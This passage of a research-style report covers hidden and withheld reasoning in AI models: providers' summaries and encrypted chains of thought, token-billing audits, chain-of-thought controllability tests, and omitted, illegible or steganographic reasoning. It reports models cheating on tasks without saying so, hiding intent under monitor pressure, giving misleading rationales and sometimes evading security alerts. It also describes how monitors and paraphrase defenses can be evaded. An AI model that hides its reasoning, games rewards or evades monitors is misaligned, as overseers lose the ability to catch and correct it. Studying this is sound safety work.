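| Soft tokens | 70 billion | Use in a finished model, without training |
| Abstract Chain-of-Thought | 32 billion, with the main results at 3 to 8 billion | Further training of existing models |
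| Diffusion with tokens only (Dream) | 7 billion | General language model |
| Diffusion with tokens and mixtures (DiffusionGemma) | 26 billion | Released general language model |

All of these models are small compared with the leading commercial ones. The designs that have run on larger models pass on the least opaque information, mixtures that mostly reduce to likely words. The two designs that feed back complete activations have been tested on models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Closer studies of what latent steps do have used even smaller models. For example, *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) compared Coconut and CODI in models with up to 4 billion parameters.

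Engels and colleagues consider it an open question whether leading models will move to latent reasoning. Companies have a reason to switch, because a model loses information each time it writes a token. But a model that has learned from human text already reasons well in words, and making it reason better without them would probably take a lot of training. Coconut failed when it was trained without written solutions to imitate, which supports this. The full-bandwidth transformer makes the switch easier, because a company can start from a partly trained ordinary model and keep its text output, and generating each token takes almost no extra computation.

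## Reasoning text that providers withhold from users

Coconut's latent thoughts are never words, so its developers cannot read them directly. Most commercial reasoning models reason in words that their providers can read, but users see at most a summary. OpenAI adopted this arrangement in September 2024 with o1, its first reasoning model.

### Why OpenAI hid o1's reasoning

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced o1, explains why the company hid the model's raw chain of thought from users. OpenAI wanted to monitor the chain of thought, for example for signs that the model was manipulating a user. Monitoring would work only if the model could write freely, so OpenAI could not train it to follow content policies or please readers in its reasoning. Without that training, the reasoning might contain things OpenAI did not want users to see.

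OpenAI also gave user experience and competitive advantage as reasons for hiding the reasoning. It acknowledged that the decision had disadvantages, and tried to make up for them by training o1 to repeat useful ideas in its answer and by showing users a model-written summary. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison objected as a developer who builds on such models, and took "competitive advantage" to mean stopping rivals from training their own models on o1's reasoning.

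Training a model on people's reactions to its reasoning makes that reasoning less useful for monitoring. A company could publish the reasoning without training on those reactions, so the monitoring argument does not strictly require secrecy. But if strange or offensive reasoning circulated online, the company would have a commercial reason to train it away. Keeping the text private reduces that pressure.

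### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google return

All three companies now withhold the raw text from the developers who build on their models, as well as from ordinary users. Anthropic used to be more open. According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, while Claude 4 models return summaries. The next table is based on the developer guides of OpenAI, Anthropic's *Thinking* and Google's *Gemini thinking*, as they stood in autumn 2026:

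| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw reasoning | Never | Never | Never |
| Summary | On request, sometimes only for verified organizations | On request for recent models | On request, but may be empty |
| Encrypted copy of the reasoning | When OpenAI does not store the conversation | With every block of reasoning | With every reasoning step |
| Token count | Separate count for reasoning | Included in the output total | Separate count for reasoning |

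Customers pay for the full reasoning whether or not they receive a summary. In a sample record from OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens were reasoning, so the customer could read at most 162 tokens, or about 14% of the output.

Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, and someone who runs one on their own computer can read every token and record the activations. OpenAI has released such a model, gpt-oss, and software that runs it can return the raw chain of thought. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* says that this text may help interpretability researchers but that developers should not show it to end users. A company that hosts an open-weight model for others can still withhold the reasoning from them.

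### Encrypted reasoning

A model often needs its earlier reasoning again, for example after it pauses for the customer's software to look something up and send back the result. If the provider has not stored the conversation, the model would otherwise have to continue without the reasoning that led to the lookup. The provider therefore sends the complete reasoning to the customer's software in encrypted form, so the customer cannot read it, and the software returns it with the next request.

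Withheld reasoning can influence replies long after the model wrote it. By default, GPT-5.6 models reuse the available reasoning from earlier turns of a conversation, and recent Claude models also keep it. A user who rereads the whole visible conversation may therefore not see all the text that affected the latest reply.

The cryptographer Matthew Green tested the encrypted blocks in *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026). Changing a block always produced an error, but both OpenAI and Anthropic accepted unaltered blocks in a different conversation, and even from a different account. In one test, GPT-5.5 reasoned about a social security number in one account. Green sent the encrypted block to a new conversation in another account, and the model produced the same number without being asked for it. Most transfers had no visible effect, but this one showed that the model can use what the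 block contains.

Green concluded in May 2026 that each company was probably using one key for all its customers. Both have since restricted the reuse of reasoning. OpenAI now removes reasoning that comes from another organization or a different family of models. From GPT-6.2 onwards, it also removes reasoning if someone has edited the earlier conversation. OpenAI describes this as a safeguard against distillation. Anthropic ties the reasoning of its newest models to the account that produced it, or to linked accounts.

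Encrypting the reasoning does not hide its length. Green gave a model a secret with instructions not to reveal it, then asked for a short calculation if one bit of the secret was 0 and a long one if the bit was 1. The visible reply was the same either way, but the size of the encrypted block and the time the model took showed which calculation it had done. Hidden reasoning can therefore leak information to users even when the model follows its instructions about what to write.

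### One request to an airline's chatbot

Suppose a passenger asks an airline's chatbot, "Can I still change tomorrow's flight?" The airline has built the chatbot on a model from one of these companies. The reply is "Yes, for $40", and the passenger sees nothing else. Behind it, the following might happen:

1. The airline's software adds a system prompt, which contains its instructions to the model, and notes from the passenger's earlier chats.
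2. The model reasons about what it needs to know.
3. It requests a tool call to look up the booking, and the airline's software runs it.
4. It asks a sub-agent, a separate run of a model with its own prompt and reasoning, to read the fare rules.
5. It reasons about the results and writes the reply.

How much each party can see depends on the service, but a typical arrangement would look like this:

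| Part of the request | Passenger | Airline | Provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | No | Yes | Yes |
| Notes from earlier chats | Usually not | Yes, if it stores them | Yes, when the model uses them |
| Raw reasoning | No | No, at most a summary | Yes |
| Tool calls and results | Usually not | Yes, if its software runs the tools | Yes |
| Sub-agent's reasoning | No | No, at most a summary | Yes, if it runs the sub-agent |
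| Reply | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The passenger and the airline are both customers in a sense, but they lack different information. The airline could show the passenger the system prompt and the tool calls, but only the provider could release the reasoning. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) points out that services built from several agents hide more than ordinary reasoning models, because the agents also use tokens to coordinate.

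If the airline has chosen a service that stores no data, the provider can check the reasoning while handling the request but may have no copy to examine later. The airline might then hold the only surviving copy, in encrypted form.

### Agents that work while the user is away

Users of always-on agents may not know when the model is working, because software keeps calling it even when nobody has just sent a message. OpenAI launched such agents, called dots, on September 29, 2026. They run on GPT-6 Astra, and each has its own cloud computer and browser. A dot can handle recurring work, delegate to sub-agents and contact its user by text message, email or Slack. A time budget guides how long it works.

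A dot's user may therefore miss actions as well as reasoning, because a small step in a long job may leave little trace in the messages and results the user can see. OpenAI tested this kind of work by giving dots a series of related tasks in which the limits on what they were allowed to do often changed without anyone saying so. It found no severe violations, but it flagged moderate ones, such as carrying information from one task into an unrelated one, in 8.6% of runs with five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% of runs with ten. The number of violations per task may not have risen much, but a longer job gives a dot more chances to overstep and its user more work to review.

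In OpenAI's other tests, the model did not behave worse when it had more time. For example, it kept trying to do something after a warning in 17.2% of runs with a simulated time budget of four minutes and 15.0% with a budget of one year. OpenAI cautions that the model did less work in the one-year setting, which may explain the lower figure.

The provider can still monitor a dot's reasoning and actions when the user is away. In evasion tests, dots almost never escaped a sensitive monitor with access to everything they wrote and did. In the system that OpenAI actually uses, they sometimes avoided triggering the highest alert, which notifies its security team. Astra's results were similar without the longer time budget, so the main change for the user is how much work happens without them seeing it.

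### How well summaries match the reasoning

If a summary were complete and accurate, withholding the raw text would matter much less. Anthropic says that its summaries preserve the key ideas of Claude's reasoning. A different model writes them, and the model that did the reasoning never sees them. No independent study appears to have tested such claims for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and outsiders would need the raw text to do so. They could summarize an open-weight model's reasoning and check the result, but that would test their own summarizer, not the companies'.

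In an example from OpenAI's guide, a model asked for the capital of France answers, "The capital of France is Paris." The summary of its reasoning describes the model considering whether to add a hint of the city's charm, but the answer contains no such hint. A customer cannot tell whether the model considered this and decided against it, or whether the summarizer made it up.

Summaries can also be missing. Users on OpenAI's developer forum found that three models, including GPT-5.4, had begun to return empty summaries at the "concise" setting (*'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*). A reply in another thread called the omission of some o3 summaries "known and expected", particularly when the model had tools (*O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*). Google warns developers that some reasoning steps have no summary because the model reasoned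 very little or the step consists of something other than text, such as an image.

Even a good summary may be unsuitable for safety work. A summarizer keeps what matters to the task, so it may omit the one sentence in thousands that would reveal misbehaviour, such as the "Let's hack" that some models wrote during training. A provider could measure how much summaries weaken monitoring by giving the same monitor raw reasoning in some cases and summaries in others, then publishing how much misbehaviour it detected with each.

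### Auditing tokens that nobody outside can see

Customers also have to trust the provider's count of hidden tokens. *CoIn* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates how much money can be at stake with a single run of OpenAI's o3 on a set of puzzles, which used 111 million tokens and cost $66,772. A dishonest provider could inflate the bill by reporting too many tokens or by padding the reasoning with worthless text. The paper presents a method for detecting both without revealing the reasoning to the customer.

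The provider first turns each reasoning token into a numerical fingerprint that reflects the meaning of the token and the surrounding block of text. It then computes a hash of each fingerprint, a short code that changes if the fingerprint does. It combines the hashes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until one hash remains, which takes ten rounds for 1,024 tokens. The provider gives this final hash to an independent auditor, which commits the provider to that list of tokens. The auditor can then pick a token at random and ask for its fingerprint and the ten other hashes needed to recompute the final hash. If the result does not match the hash the provider gave earlier, the provider has changed something.

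This shows that the provider has a list of the right length, but the list could be full of nonsense. CoIn also uses small neural networks to check whether the sampled tokens fit their block and whether the block is relevant to the answer. It caught up to 94.7% of inflated samples when there were three fake tokens for every real one, but it caught only 40.1% when 10% of the tokens were fake.

The networks also wrongly rejected about 12% of genuine blocks as irrelevant to the answer, and about 17% of genuine token samples as a poor fit for their block. Sun and colleagues explain that real reasoning includes passages that do not contribute to the answer. These are not the error rates for whole bills, because a full audit can examine more blocks before it reaches a verdict. CoIn cannot work without the provider's cooperation, but a provider that fails an audit may have to reveal the hidden reasoning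 to defend itself, which gives it a reason not to take part.

Two other methods rely less on the reasoning itself. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) introduces PALACE, which estimates from the question and answer how long the reasoning should have been. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025) addresses a subtler form of overcharging, which is possible even when the customer can read all the text. A provider could claim that its model produced "Morocco" as the three tokens "Mor", "oc" and "co" when it had produced only one. The audit collects statistical evidence over many replies to detect reported counts that are too high to be plausible.

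Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Token Inflation*, tested how far a dishonest provider could inflate its counts without failing these audits:

| Audit | What it checks | Inflation that escaped detection |
|---|---|---|
| CoIn | Whether the reasoning looks relevant | 1,469% |
| PALACE | Whether the length is plausible | 247% |
| Statistical test | Whether counts are consistent over many replies | 50.85% |

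At the highest rate, an honest bill of $100 would become about $1,569. These are the worst results for each method, and they show that CoIn's detection rate depends heavily on the kind of cheating the auditor expects, not that any provider has cheated. Hoque and colleagues attribute the weakness to the evidence, which the company under audit supplies in each case. An auditor can use a relevance score to check that a passage would make sense as reasoning, but not that the model generated it. They recommend evidence that the provider does not control, such as records from secure hardware, cryptographic proofs or results from a third party that reruns the model.

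*Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes TokenProv, a system for agents that make many calls through intermediaries, where a bill might include one call twice or omit another. Providers sign a receipt for each call, and customers can check the bill against the receipts. Across five models, the system processed requests at 94–107% of the normal rate and added 54–66 milliseconds of work to each. A signed receipt proves who issued the count, but not that the count is right. To prove that the count is right, providers can use secure hardware, or commit to evidence in advance and produce a proof if someone asks for an audit.

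Even correct token counts don't show what the reasoning contained, but they matter for research on hidden computation as well as for billing. For example, the tests of GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon relied on OpenAI's count of reasoning tokens. Billing audits check for overcounting, whereas these researchers need to know that the model produced no reasoning tokens when the reported count is zero.

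### Copying, candour and outside checks

Providers have good reasons to keep some of this text private. A rival that collected enough of it could train on it and reproduce part of a model's ability at much lower cost. Hoque and colleagues add that exposed reasoning can help attackers get around a model's safety training and can reveal private information. OpenAI's original argument for withholding reasoning was that it is more useful to a monitor if nobody trains it to look good. A separate summarizer helps because any pressure to produce presentable text then falls on the summarizer rather than on the reasoning model.

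These arguments justify withholding the text from the public, but they are much weaker for independent evaluators, who could agree to keep it confidential. Without special access, an evaluator sees only what a customer sees. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, did not have access to GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning. Such an evaluator can see that a model behaved well in a test, but cannot check whether the model wrote in its reasoning that it was being tested.

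Measures against copying can also obstruct research that does not need the reasoning text. Anthropic warns that several recent Claude models may refuse requests to write out their internal reasoning in a reply, under a category called "reasoning_extraction". Anthropic's system blocked LatentMathBench on Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 with a message that mentioned reverse engineering and copying model outputs, although the test requires only a single number as an answer. The benchmark therefore has no Claude results to compare with Astra's.

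## Reasoning left out of the chain of thought or coded into it

A provider that keeps the raw chain of thought can read every word its model wrote. But some of the reasoning behind the answer may be missing from the text or written in a form nobody can read, in which case the provider has little advantage over its customers.

Suppose an office manager asks a model to choose a day for a staff picnic. The prompt contains weather forecasts for three days and a remark that the director likes Saturdays. The model answers "Saturday". Its reasoning could fail to show how it decided in four ways:

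| Problem | What the model writes | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | "Saturday it is." | The model compared the forecasts without writing anything about them |
| A different rationale | "Saturday has the least chance of rain." | The director's preference decided the matter |
| Illegible text | "Sat dry-lean, vantage hold, go Sat" | The words helped the model decide, but a reader can't tell how |
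| Steganographic reasoning | A list of sandwich fillings | The order of the fillings records how the days compare, and the model reads it back before answering |

When a model leaves its reasoning out of the chain of thought or writes a different rationale, the actual reasoning stays in the activations, so it is limited to what the model can compute without writing down intermediate results. Illegible or steganographic text can carry those results from the last layer back to the first, so the hidden reasoning can be as long as an ordinary chain of thought.

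### Evidence missing from GPT-6 Astra's reasoning

According to OpenAI's system card, Astra became harder to monitor mainly because its short chains of thought often left out or weakened the evidence a monitor needed. In three of the tests, the gap in monitorability between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol largely closed when the researchers compared longer chains of thought of similar length.

The gap remained in two other tests, one of which shows how a model's stated rationale can differ from the cause of its answer. The testers asked health questions with and without a patient's opinion in the prompt. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave grounds that looked independent of the opinion. The effect shows up only across many answers, so nobody can tell which rationales were misleading. However, Astra's final answers acknowledged the opinion more often than Sol's did, so a monitor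 that read only the answers did better with Astra.

Astra also had a milder problem with wording. On programming tasks that gave the models a reason to break a rule, Sol tended to write openly that it was bypassing the constraint, while Astra often described the same kind of workaround as ordinary code organization. OpenAI considers Astra's wording less legible and consistent with more motivated reasoning, but does not treat it as proof of deliberate concealment.

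Some models also leave their intentions out of the chain of thought without being asked to. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes training that led two open models to exploit flaws in their tasks. OpenAI's GPT-OSS usually wrote something like "let's cheat" first, but Kimi did not, so a monitor that looked for such remarks would miss Kimi's exploits.

### The CoT-Control test

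A model may leave reasoning out simply because it writes less. Supervisors would have more reason to worry if it could choose what its reasoning reveals. In March 2026, OpenAI began testing a simpler version of this ability, called CoT controllability. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* describes the test, CoT-Control, which contains more than 13,000 tasks. Each task combines a problem from an existing benchmark with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to use only lowercase letters, avoid a relevant word or add a given word to every sentence. The score is the share of chains of thought that follow the instruction.

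The 13 models in the first round scored between 0.1% and 15.4%. They often noted in their reasoning that they were breaking the rule but kept breaking it. Larger models did somewhat better, but control declined with longer reasoning and with more reinforcement learning. In one small OLMo model, reinforcement learning on mathematics cut the score more than tenfold. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised their scores only slightly. OpenAI found these results reassuring but planned to repeat the test on new models as an early warning.

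The warning came within six months:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens | 1.7% | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| AISI | Not given | 48% | 93% |

OpenAI compares chains of thought of similar length because longer ones are harder to control and Astra writes shorter ones. AISI also found that Astra was less able to control its reasoning as it got longer.

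Two examples show what the scores measure. In one, the models had to solve a physics problem while writing in alternating capital and lowercase letters. All three found the right answer, but only Astra followed the rule, starting its calculation with "SuRvIvAl PrObAbIlItY". In the other, they had to name the official known as the "masked man on the white horse" while thinking about something else. GPT-5.5 and Sol both mentioned William Clark in their reasoning. Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and then answered correctly.

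Anyone can follow the calculation despite the odd capitals. The scene at the desk hides how the model reached its answer, but the question required only recall, so the description may have helped the model no more than filler tokens would. Neither example shows Astra hiding a long calculation behind unrelated text.

### Why the early scores were so low

Part of the early failure comes from the models' habitual way of opening their reasoning. Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis (2026), in *The First Few Tokens Matter*, examined how two open models, Qwen3-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B, begin their reasoning. Without special instructions, each gave the word "Okay" a probability above 99% as its first token. Instructions such as writing in capitals or in Spanish barely lowered that probability, although they made openings that followed the instruction more likely.

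When the researchers prevented the models from starting with "Okay" or "Alright", average compliance rose from 7.8% to 25.4% for Qwen and from 2.9% to 22.5% for OLMo. Adding an example of compliant reasoning to the prompt raised it further, to 49.0% and 37.4%. The low scores were therefore partly due to the models' tendency to begin with a stock opening. A model can begin with "Okay" and still leave out a crucial fact later, so such scores may have understated the kind of control that matters for supervision.

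Leaving words out also seems to be a different ability from adding words or changing the style. Across twelve models, those that were better at one were, if anything, slightly worse at the other. In a test where a monitor had to identify the physics theorems behind an answer, models that were better at avoiding a given word tended to be harder to monitor (correlation −0.55), while those that were better at adding words or changing style tended to be easier. These correlations are weak evidence, since they come from only twelve models and noisy tests and varied from test to test, but they are still a reason to report each kind of control separately.

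Van Deventer and colleagues also cite work by Haskins and others, who trained models on documents about monitoring. Models with more control over their reasoning were more likely to obscure it after this training, but control over capital letters did not predict this. Astra's control over capital letters is therefore probably the least worrying part of its result. However, its score rose on all eight types of instruction in OpenAI's test, so the increase does not depend on control over letters.

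As with the wider decline in monitorability, OpenAI is fairly confident that neither architecture changes nor direct pressure on the reasoning explains this increase, but is still investigating the cause. Astra's control grew during reinforcement learning, which had not happened with OpenAI's previous models, whereas OLMo's control fell. The increase also correlated with Astra's greater ability to work without written reasoning. A model that depends less on its written reasoning can presumably change it more freely, but the correlation alone does not prove this.

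OpenAI's first results may also have been too reassuring about other companies' models. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scores very highly on CoT-Control, above newer models, and that nobody knew this when the model was released because the test did not yet exist.

### A penalty that reached the written reasoning

A developer can teach a model to omit things without intending to. Reinforcement learning has a model attempt a task many times and makes the attempts with higher rewards more likely in future. Suppose a programming task has a shortcut that passes the tests without solving the problem, and the reward is

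R = r − λm

Here r is 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail, m is 1 if the model mentions the shortcut and 0 otherwise, and λ is the size of the penalty. If λ is 0.3, the possible attempts earn these rewards:

- An honest attempt that fails: 0
- A shortcut that the model mentions: 0.7
- A shortcut that the model does not mention: 1
- An honest attempt that passes: 1

With the penalty, an honest solution gets more reward than a shortcut the model mentions in its chain of thought, but a shortcut it doesn't mention gets the same reward as the honest solution. If the honest solution is hard to find, training will mostly reinforce taking the shortcut without mentioning it.

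Google accidentally applied such a penalty to a model's reasoning. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, use the case to explain why Google does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the figures from a small training run that did not contribute to any released model. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took silently rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

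If the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, these percentages imply that it left about 11 unmentioned. If the number of shortcuts then grew by the same 26% as the suspicious features, it would have taken 126 by the end and left about 46 unmentioned. The number it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. On this rough estimate, the model had learned to take more shortcuts without mentioning them, but it still mentioned most of the shortcuts it took.

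In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at roughly the same rate. This suggests that the penalty caused the decline, though one small run cannot show how large the effect would be in a leading model.

Training did not change the model's architecture, including its number of layers and serial depth, so someone who knew only the design would have had no reason to expect the reasoning to become less informative. Training could remove the remarks about shortcuts because the model did not need them. A simple shortcut requires little planning, which the model could do in its activations.

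OpenAI researchers had warned of this danger in 2025. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues used GPT-4o to read the reasoning of a stronger model, o3-mini, and catch it cheating on programming tasks. They also found that when training put too much pressure on a model to satisfy such a monitor, the model kept cheating but hid its intent.

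Even a company that never grades the reasoning may put pressure on it indirectly. In small experiments, *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* penalized models only for admitting in their final answer that they had cheated, but the admission also disappeared from their reasoning. One likely explanation is that the same parameters produce both texts, so a habit learned in one carries over to the other. An answer is also more likely to omit the admission if the reasoning before it does, so rewarding such answers reinforces that reasoning too. OpenAI is confident that it put no direct pressure on Astra's reasoning, but that does not rule out indirect pressure.

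### Reasoning that people cannot follow

Reasoning can also become hard to read even when nobody penalizes it. OpenAI has published reasoning from a model it calls exp-rl-cap-late. One passage, about whether anyone would notice the model running code, includes the words "they can inspect vantage of conversation". The word "vantage" makes little sense there, but a reader can still work out what the sentence is about.

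AISI found that Astra reasons in a more compressed style than Sol or GPT-5.5. People can generally understand it, but phrases with no clear meaning have become more common. AISI expects that some of these phrases, such as the names of a company's internal categories, would make sense to someone who knew the context. AISI tested only single replies, but it has preliminary evidence that Astra's reasoning becomes less legible later in long tasks, when supervisors may most need to understand it.

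Unreadable text in a chain of thought may help a model reach its answer, or it may be useless. In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025), Arun Jose studied 14 reasoning models and found that many produced unreadable passages before giving a clear answer. When Jose made a model answer using only the readable parts of its reasoning, accuracy fell by 53%, which suggests that the unreadable parts contributed something. But when the same model attempted a question several times, its less readable attempts were no more accurate than the others. The models may have used the unreadable passages without gaining any accuracy from the unreadability itself.

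### Why coding is harder than omission

Steganographic reasoning requires much more of a model than leaving a thought out, which only requires not writing it. In the picnic example, the model has to compare the forecasts, encode the result in the order of the fillings and still produce a plausible shopping list. On a later pass, it has to recognize that the order means something and decode it into a comparison of days. Encoding and decoding use up some of the layers that the model needs for the problem itself.

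The cover text also limits how much information the model can store. A shopping list allows only a few sensible tokens at each point, while an openly written calculation can use any token. The code is also hard to learn. Encoding and decoding are each useless without the other, and ordinary training is unlikely to produce both at once by chance.

In *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning* (2023), Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt trained models to encode intermediate steps in text that a reader would not understand, and the models solved more problems as a result. This shows that models can learn to do this in simple settings, but it does not show that they develop the ability without such training.

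Penalties might encourage coded reasoning, however. Skaf and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Can Learn and Generalize Steganographic Chain-of-Thought under Process Supervision*, penalized particular strings in reasoning that a model needed for its task. The model replaced them with other strings and went on solving the task in the same way. It also applied its substitutions to similar strings it had not seen in training. A penalty may therefore produce a code when a model needs the penalized words, unlike in Google's run, where the model did not need them and could drop them.

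OpenAI's finding that Astra shows no sign of steganographic reasoning rests mainly on a test with mathematics problems that Astra normally needs at least 1,000 tokens to solve. The researchers asked Astra to work on the problems unnoticed during a programming job, and a monitor with access to everything it wrote and did always detected the mathematics. The test is well designed, because a correct answer with no visible mathematics would have been a strong sign of hidden reasoning. But the monitor was looking specifically for irrelevant mathematics, and the test measured what Astra could do when asked. It does not show what a model could learn if training rewarded encoded reasoning over many thousands of attempts.

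### Paraphrasing as a test

A provider can check for a code by having another model paraphrase the reasoning, then having the original model continue from the paraphrase. If the original model had encoded a comparison of days in the order of a list of sandwich fillings, the paraphrase might reorder the fillings and lose the comparison. A model that relied on the ordinary meaning of its text should do about as well as before.

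Roger and Greenblatt tested paraphrasing as a defense against the codes they had built. Under the right conditions, at most about three bits of information survived per kilobyte of text (roughly 170 words). Three bits can distinguish eight possibilities, which is enough to record a day of the week but far less than a long calculation would need.

Paraphrasing tests can be hard to interpret. Accuracy may fall because the paraphrase contains a mistake or omits a useful detail, rather than because it destroyed a code. If accuracy stays the same, the model may have used the plain meaning of the text or not used the text at all, so paraphrasing cannot detect reasoning left out of the chain of thought. Because a paraphrase is meant to preserve the content of a text, it also works better against codes that depend on wording than against codes that depend on what the text is about.

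### Decoding what the model wrote

Researchers might also be able to translate coded reasoning back into words. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) suggests that a separate AI system could recover readable reasoning from a model that does not provide it. The recovered text would only need to be complete enough for a monitor to notice any reasoning about a dangerous action.

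Ching Fang and Samuel Marks tried this in *Unsupervised Decoding of Encoded Reasoning Using Language Model Interpretability* (2025). They trained a 70-billion-parameter open model to write its reasoning in a simple cipher that replaces each letter with another, and its answers in plain English. They then applied the logit lens, the technique that revealed numbers at DeepSeek V3's dots. In the middle and later layers, the most probable tokens were often the English words that the cipher encoded. By combining these tokens with automatic paraphrasing, they reconstructed much of the reasoning without the key.

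Their model was an easy case, because it had first learned to reason in English and the cipher only changed the spelling. If a model learned new meanings for words over long training, its activations might contain no English version of its reasoning to recover. The text would also look normal, whereas text in a cipher is visibly encoded.

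## What a provider can do to limit or reveal hidden computation

A provider can limit or reveal hidden computation when it chooses a model's design, sets the rewards for training and decides how customers may run the finished model. These choices come much earlier than decoding the model's private code, which is a last resort. No single measure covers every kind of hidden computation, and several help only the provider and leave users no better informed.

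### Limiting and disclosing depth

A model's design sets the longest chain of steps it can take without writing, so a company can limit this kind of hidden computation before training the model. Redwood Research wants companies to track and disclose their models' NLS depth, its measure of that chain's length. Some looped models can run at several depths, so the most important figure would be the greatest depth a company uses in practice. Redwood also suggests that companies report any distillation from much deeper models.

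The number is easy to work out. Redwood says that consumer AI models can already calculate a good bound from its definition and a description of the architecture. A limit would be more burdensome because it would rule out some designs. Suppose regulators set it at 20,000, a little above the depth of the deepest open model that reasons in text. The imaginary 60-layer model from earlier, with a depth of 5,160, could run all its layers three times (15,480) but could not take four latent steps (20,640). So far, providers would lose little, because latent reasoning has done little or no better than written reasoning in published tests of mathematics.

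The main objection is that depth is an imperfect proxy for hidden computation. Google's accidental penalty made a model's reasoning less informative without changing the model's depth. In one test, GPT-6 Astra followed seven times as many silent updates as GPT-4, though it has at most twice the depth if Pachocki's figure is right. Redwood accepts that its measure ignores such effects, but replies that a company can determine a model's depth before training, from the architecture, the training recipe and the planned use. Nobody can test how monitorable a model is until it exists, and testers must then agree on which tasks to use and how to draw out the model's full ability. By then the company has paid for the training and has a strong reason to release the model.

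That reply is convincing for decisions about what to build, but it doesn't help a company decide whether a finished model is safe to release, and Redwood presents depth as a complement to tests. Disclosing depth would also narrow some disputes about existing models. Redwood thinks the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant cause of Astra's lower monitorability, while Korbak believed that architecture was not the cause. Outsiders could judge this disagreement better if they knew the depths of Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol.

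### Keeping rewards off the reasoning

Limiting depth does not stop a model from leaving out or disguising reasoning that it could write down. The simplest protection is not to base any reward or penalty on the chain of thought, and Google's training run is good evidence for this approach. The policy can be hard to keep. OpenAI also aims to avoid grading reasoning, but it accidentally graded the reasoning of several models during training, including GPT-5.4 mini. It found no clear loss of monitorability, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

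The policy takes little computing power, but the company has to tolerate strange or offensive reasoning. The policy also does not remove the indirect pressure from rewards on the final answer.

Leaving the reasoning alone doesn't guarantee that it will be informative. Some researchers had reported that chains of thought become more monitorable on their own early in reinforcement learning. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* tested this across several model families and found that the improvement depends strongly on the training data. Diverse data and instruction-following examples are important.

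### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the output

A company could instead reward the reasoning deliberately, without grading what it says. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, trained models to write chains of thought that are informative about their own outputs. For each prompt x, the model makes n attempts, each with a chain of thought z and an output o. Software then calculates how probable each output would be after every one of the n chains of thought. The reward for attempt i is

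rᵢ = (1/|oᵢ|) × [ln p(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − ln((1/n) Σₖ p(oᵢ | x, zₖ))]

where |oᵢ| is the number of tokens in the output. In the picnic example, suppose the model makes four attempts and one of them ends in the single token "Saturday". After its own chain of thought, "Saturday" had a probability of 0.8. After the other three it would have had 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2, so the average over all four is 0.4. The reward is ln 0.8 − ln 0.4, or about 0.69. If the chain of thought had been empty chatter that left "Saturday" no more likely than the others did, the reward would have been zero.

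The training also gives the same reward to the most informative quarter of the attempts for each prompt, so the model improves mainly by fixing its least informative reasoning. A penalty discourages the model from changing which outputs follow a given chain of thought. Without it, the model could earn rewards by inventing a code in which, say, a mention of sandwiches means Saturday. The method uses no monitor or examples of bad behaviour, so the model gets no feedback about how to evade a particular monitor.

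Anwar and colleagues first tried to repair three models whose reasoning had become less informative. One was GPT-OSS-120B after training to write shorter chains of thought. On hard science questions, the new training recovered 56% of the lost monitorability, as rated by another model, and kept 80% of the saving in tokens. The other two had learned to hide misbehaviour, a small Qwen model through training against a monitor and another copy of GPT-OSS-120B through reading documents about monitoring:

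| Model | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, programming | Attempts that cheat | 86.3% | 26.6% |
| | Attempts that solve the problem honestly | 11.2% | 48.6% |
| | Cheating that a monitor of the reasoning catches | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, customer support | Replies that deny a known product defect | 55.6% | 24.5% |
| | Denials that a monitor of the reasoning catches | 39.5% | 93.1% |

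Longer reasoning does not explain the programming result. When the researchers simply rewarded Qwen for writing more, until its chains of thought were about as long, the monitor caught only 3.9% of the cheating. Without the penalty on private codes, the monitor caught 54.5% of the cheating but wrongly flagged 20.1% of the other attempts, compared with 3.9% wrongly flagged with it.

The method also made it easier to monitor a model whose reasoning had not been damaged. On three safety benchmarks, a monitor used part of the model's reasoning to predict whether the reply would be unsafe. The method raised the monitor's balanced accuracy by 5 to 11 percentage points, on a scale where guessing scores 50%.

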